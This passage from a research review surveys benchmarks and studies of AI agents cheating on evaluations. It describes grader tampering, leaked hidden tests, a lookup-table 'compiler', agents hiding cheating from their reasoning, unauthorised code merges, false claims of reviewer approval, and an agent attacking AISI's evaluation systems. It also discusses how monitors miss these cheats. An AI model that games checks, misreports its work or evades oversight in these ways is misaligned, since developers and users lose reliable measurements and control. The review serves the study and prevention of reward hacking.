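| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | Leakage, proxy gaming |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | Sequence manipulation, proxy gaming |
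| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | Leakage, special-casing |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | Sequence manipulation, proxy gaming |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, sequence manipulation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |

A model's ability is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed the most tasks correctly, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but their cheating rates were near opposite ends of the table.

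A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that training matters more than capability. V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times as high, with a large gap in all four families, although the two models succeeded at similar rates (77.8 percent for V3 and 81.2 percent for R1-Zero). Since both had the same shortcuts available, R1-Zero must have found them more often or used more of the ones it found.

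That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was trained with it directly from the base model, so it also missed any restraint V3 learned from its examples. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where the models that relied more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning cheated more. But those companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to sort the models this way with confidence.

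The harder versions kept the same shortcuts but made honest solutions longer, with more data, tighter time limits and extra hidden checks. A typical honest success took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, even for the two Claude models that had not cheated before, though each of those two increases is too small to be reliable on its own. The paper describes this as a complexity threshold beyond which cheating returns, but two difficulty levels can't establish a threshold because a steady rise would produce the same figures.

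Exploit rates also rose when agents had to complete several steps in sequence, with a sharp jump at five steps. The fifth step is the first that an honest agent can't confirm it got right, because the grader checks it against material the agent can't see. Greater ability might therefore reduce cheating on a fixed set of tasks by making honest work easier, but that benefit could disappear if developers keep giving capable models longer and harder tasks.

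Changing the environment affected the exploit rate more than most differences between models did. Four protective measures together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Used alone, moving the grader outside the agent's environment and making it stricter lowered the exploit rate to 3.8 percent, restricting file access lowered it to 4.1 percent, checking each step to 4.4 percent, and randomising file names or intermediate results to 5.2 percent. If the four measures had acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.3 percent, slightly higher than the observed 0.8 percent.

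The 6.5 percent baseline is higher than the 4.6 percent average of the 13 standard rates, possibly because it includes some harder tasks or longer sequences. Even so, the reduction is large enough that comparing an old model on an open benchmark with a new one on a protected benchmark would be misleading.

The kinds of exploit also differ between models. Leakage, which the boundary rule classes as an automated-evaluator exploit, was the main kind among the models that rarely cheated. Tampering, which it classes under scoring and training code, was a main kind only for o1, o4-mini, o3 and R1-Zero. Models may move from fooling the evaluator to altering it as they become more willing to cheat, but a model with a rate of 0.6 percent can have produced only a handful of exploits. The benchmark also ranks tampering first when it assigns a primary category, so it counts a run that both copied an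 answer and edited a file as tampering.

### Rates that fall, rise and stay level

In cybersecurity tests, by contrast, AISI found no clear trend with capability. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor read records of models trying to retrieve a hidden string by attacking a defined target, and flagged actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. There were five models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI thinks that the details of each model's training matter more than capability. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, but a steep one should have been visible.

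In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models did better. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software from scratch, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the held-out tests, which used the features together. The "reward hacking gap" is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

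Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. The gap grew with program length. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, or roughly 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. Length was only a rough predictor because some short programs combine their features in difficult ways.

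Much of this gap isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. The database agent had written working code for each feature, but the parts didn't share the information they needed for a combined query. Zhao and colleagues don't regard that as deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. A weak programmer who tried and failed to fit the parts together would have the same gap, so capable models may get better results largely because they program better.

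Adding visible tests didn't reliably narrow the gap, either. When the added tests combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on a C compiler.

The compiler task also produced the most blatant exploit. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up. That program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones, but the search software choosing between versions kept the lookup program because its visible score was higher. The chance that an exploit gets used therefore depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

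In contrast to the SpecBench result, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models of mid-2026, than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These are mostly automated-evaluator exploits, because the model only read the scorer's material.

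METR gives no percentage, but the model cheated often enough to undermine METR's estimate of its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400) when it left them out. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

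The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has the widest spread of all. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports the rates for the Claude models and Grok.

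| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models have the lowest rates, so high capability doesn't make a high rate inevitable. But OpenAI and Anthropic built all seven models with the lowest rates, which makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from that of the developer's methods. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model at 4 percent might cheat every time in one scenario and never in the rest, or occasionally in all of them.

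### Why the results disagree

The studies use one name for different things. Zhao and colleagues count any failure that the visible tests miss, while AISI counts attempts to break the rules, whether or not they worked. Gray Swan's definition is even wider. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and filed no report. The agent behaved badly, but it didn't interfere with anything that measured its work, so the case may cross no boundary.

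Tests also differ in the opportunities they offer for hacking, and a single model's results can vary widely between them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80 percent of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In Cursor's audit, the same model's score fell by less than one point when the company cut off access to known answers.

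The wording of the task adds more variation. METR warns that prompts can influence the rates it observes. Rogero reproduces METR's 2025 figures for o3 on one task, which ranged from 70 to 95 percent across five prompts. The highest followed an instruction to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, so the variation isn't even in the direction one would expect. (With few runs per prompt, some of it may be chance.)

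Comparisons across developers are also hard to interpret. According to Rogero, Cursor's audit found more cheating among more capable models except for the GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same except for the Claude models. SpecBench found the opposite trend. Rogero concludes that the evidence on frequency is mixed, which seems right. If each developer's methods change the cheating rate more than a generation of progress does, a chart of that rate against capability for all models will mostly show which companies' models are at each end of the capability range.

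Detection may also vary with capability. A published rate covers only the exploits that somebody noticed, so a model that hides its cheating well will appear honest. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with a written justification, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed many of the rest. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time.

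AI monitors that read the actions also have trouble finding cheats. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test built from 169 records of research agents at work. The average record contains 264 commands, and typically only one is a cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best model at finding the exact commands, scoring 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Deciding whether a run contains any cheating is easier than locating the command, so monitors like AISI's may be better than this score suggests. AISI still treats its rates as lower bounds.

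This makes the low recent rates for OpenAI's models harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. It wrote that a later model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Gray Swan's results contain no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Better training is also a plausible explanation for the low rate, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

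Planted exploits, like those in Roth and colleagues' text games, avoid part of the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in realistic command-line tasks and tests whether warnings in the prompt also prevent exploits that the warnings don't mention. Because the researchers choose how many exploits to plant, this method can measure how readily models find and use them, but not how often ordinary tasks contain them.

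### Have exploits moved from simulators to code?

The older collections contain many cases involving simulated creatures and video games, while most cases from 2025 and 2026 involve test suites, answer files and scoring programs. Rogero describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks. This pattern could mean that models stopped exploiting simulator bugs as they became more capable.

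A change in what developers train is at least as good an explanation. Sims's creatures could only move their joints, so they could not reach a scoring program. A coding agent works in a folder of files, often alongside the tests, and may never interact with a physics engine. In the formula, o fell for simulators and rose for evaluators and code, which would change the mix of cases even if the models had stayed the same.

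Testing current models in simulated settings helps to separate the explanations. Çağatan and Zhao ran language models on the old gridworlds, and the models still collected observed reward without earning the hidden reward, though those environments mostly test exploits of sensors and badly chosen goals. The planted bugs in Roth and colleagues' text games are closer to simulator exploits. Models triggered these bugs more often than any other planted exploit, although some of this was probably accidental. Neither result suggests that capable models have stopped exploiting faulty rules when they encounter them.

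Access doesn't explain everything. All 13 models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* could edit the same files, but tampering was a main kind of exploit for only four. Some attacks require skill that earlier models lacked. An agent from 2023 with the same access as OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would almost certainly not have got into Hugging Face's servers. Still, the general shift away from simulators seems to come mostly from a change in the tasks. Nobody has published the cleanest test, which would give older and newer models the same environment, with both a faulty simulator and a scorer they could reach.

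The early evidence that capability itself matters also came from simulations. In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on badly chosen goals in areas such as traffic control, and varied the agents' size and training. Larger agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and sometimes the change was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let a car merge on to the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed because a merging car slows down the many cars already on the highway.

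That result is now mainly of historical interest. The agents were small networks, each trained from scratch on a single task, and the traffic example crosses no boundary because speed was the wrong goal. Recent studies of language models haven't reproduced a general rise with capability. The sudden changes are still a reason not to assume that trends in weak models will continue smoothly in strong ones.

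### The prospects for each class

No study has tracked exploit rates by boundary class over successive generations of models. The closest thing to a time series is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports. It charts the severity of incidents by month from January 2025 to June 2026, but it doesn't sort them by boundary, and nobody knows how many sessions produced no report. It labels 328 cases as sycophancy, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as test tampering, but those totals depend heavily on what annoys users enough to report. Gray Swan runs new releases on its benchmarks, so its tracker could eventually become a time series, though its single rate combines several classes.

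The forecasts that follow therefore rest on the three factors and on scattered evidence.

Sensor exploits will probably become more common wherever developers reward speed, because more models will be trained against clocks and profilers. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, seven models cheated on more than 1 percent of standard tasks, and all seven had their highest exploit rate in program optimisation, one of four task families. The rate for o3 was 14.5 percent in program optimisation and 7.5 percent in data processing. Those figures include edits to the measuring code as well as tricks that fool a clock. Timers are also relatively easy to fix, so each known exploit may soon stop working. There is too little recent evidence to tell whether exploits of cameras and other physical sensors will become more or less common.

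Simulator exploits have become a smaller share of reported cases, but their frequency per opportunity may not have changed. They could become common again if more developers train agents in learned world models or among simulated customers and tools. A language model that can read a simulator's code would find its faults much faster than an evolving creature could, which raises d. Developers can also use such a model to find and fix the faults first.

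Opportunities to exploit automated evaluators are growing quickly as developers give agents longer tasks and use programs and AI judges to score more of their training. The best evidence of an actual increase within one company comes from Cursor's audit, where losing access to known answers lowered Opus 4.8's score far more than Opus 4.6's. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate suggests that training can counteract such an increase. This class will probably produce the most cases for some time, even if the rate per run falls.

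Greater capability has opposing effects on how often models exploit human raters' judgement. A model that is usually right gains less approval from persuasion, but a more capable model is also better at persuading, and people are less able to check the long and difficult work it does. These exploits may therefore become rarer on easy questions and remain common on hard ones. Testing this would require comparing how often successive models mislead the same people about the same work, which no study has done.

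Greater ability should matter most in the scoring and training code class, because altering a protected system takes skill at every stage. Models also now work with more tools and wider permissions. If developers do nothing, this class should grow as a share of all exploits, much as in the invented example. Putting the scorer outside the agent's reach works against this growth by lowering o for the easy attacks, though capable agents may then attempt harder ones. No model is known to have altered the code that updates it, so any statement about a trend there would be a guess.

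Cases that cross no boundary will probably continue at any level of capability. A more capable model pursues a badly chosen goal more effectively, as Pan and colleagues' traffic agents did. But a language model can also recognize that the goal is wrong if it has been trained to take what people usually want into account. How often each happens is unknown.

### When the rate stays level and the harm grows

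AISI argues that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if models cheat no more often, because capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. Outcomes already vary widely, though a table of exploit rates would count each case as one run. Opus 4.8 spoiled a benchmark score by copying a known bug fix, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to learn how a test was scored.

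Rogero is more confident that reward hacks are becoming more sophisticated than that they are becoming more frequent, and cites a sequence of cases from 2026 in support. The sequence is suggestive, but like other case collections it is biased towards striking exploits. It also follows the growth in what agents are allowed to do. A 2024 model with no internet access could not have attacked anyone's website.

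Cheating also does harm outside tests. Transluce found overselling and, in around 2 percent of real coding sessions, severe cases of agents evading oversight. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If that share stayed at 2 percent while sessions grew tenfold, incidents would also grow tenfold, and agents with wider permissions could do more harm in each.

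The damage a model does by cheating depends on how secure the systems around it are, as one of AISI's tests illustrates. The testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service, from which it tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.
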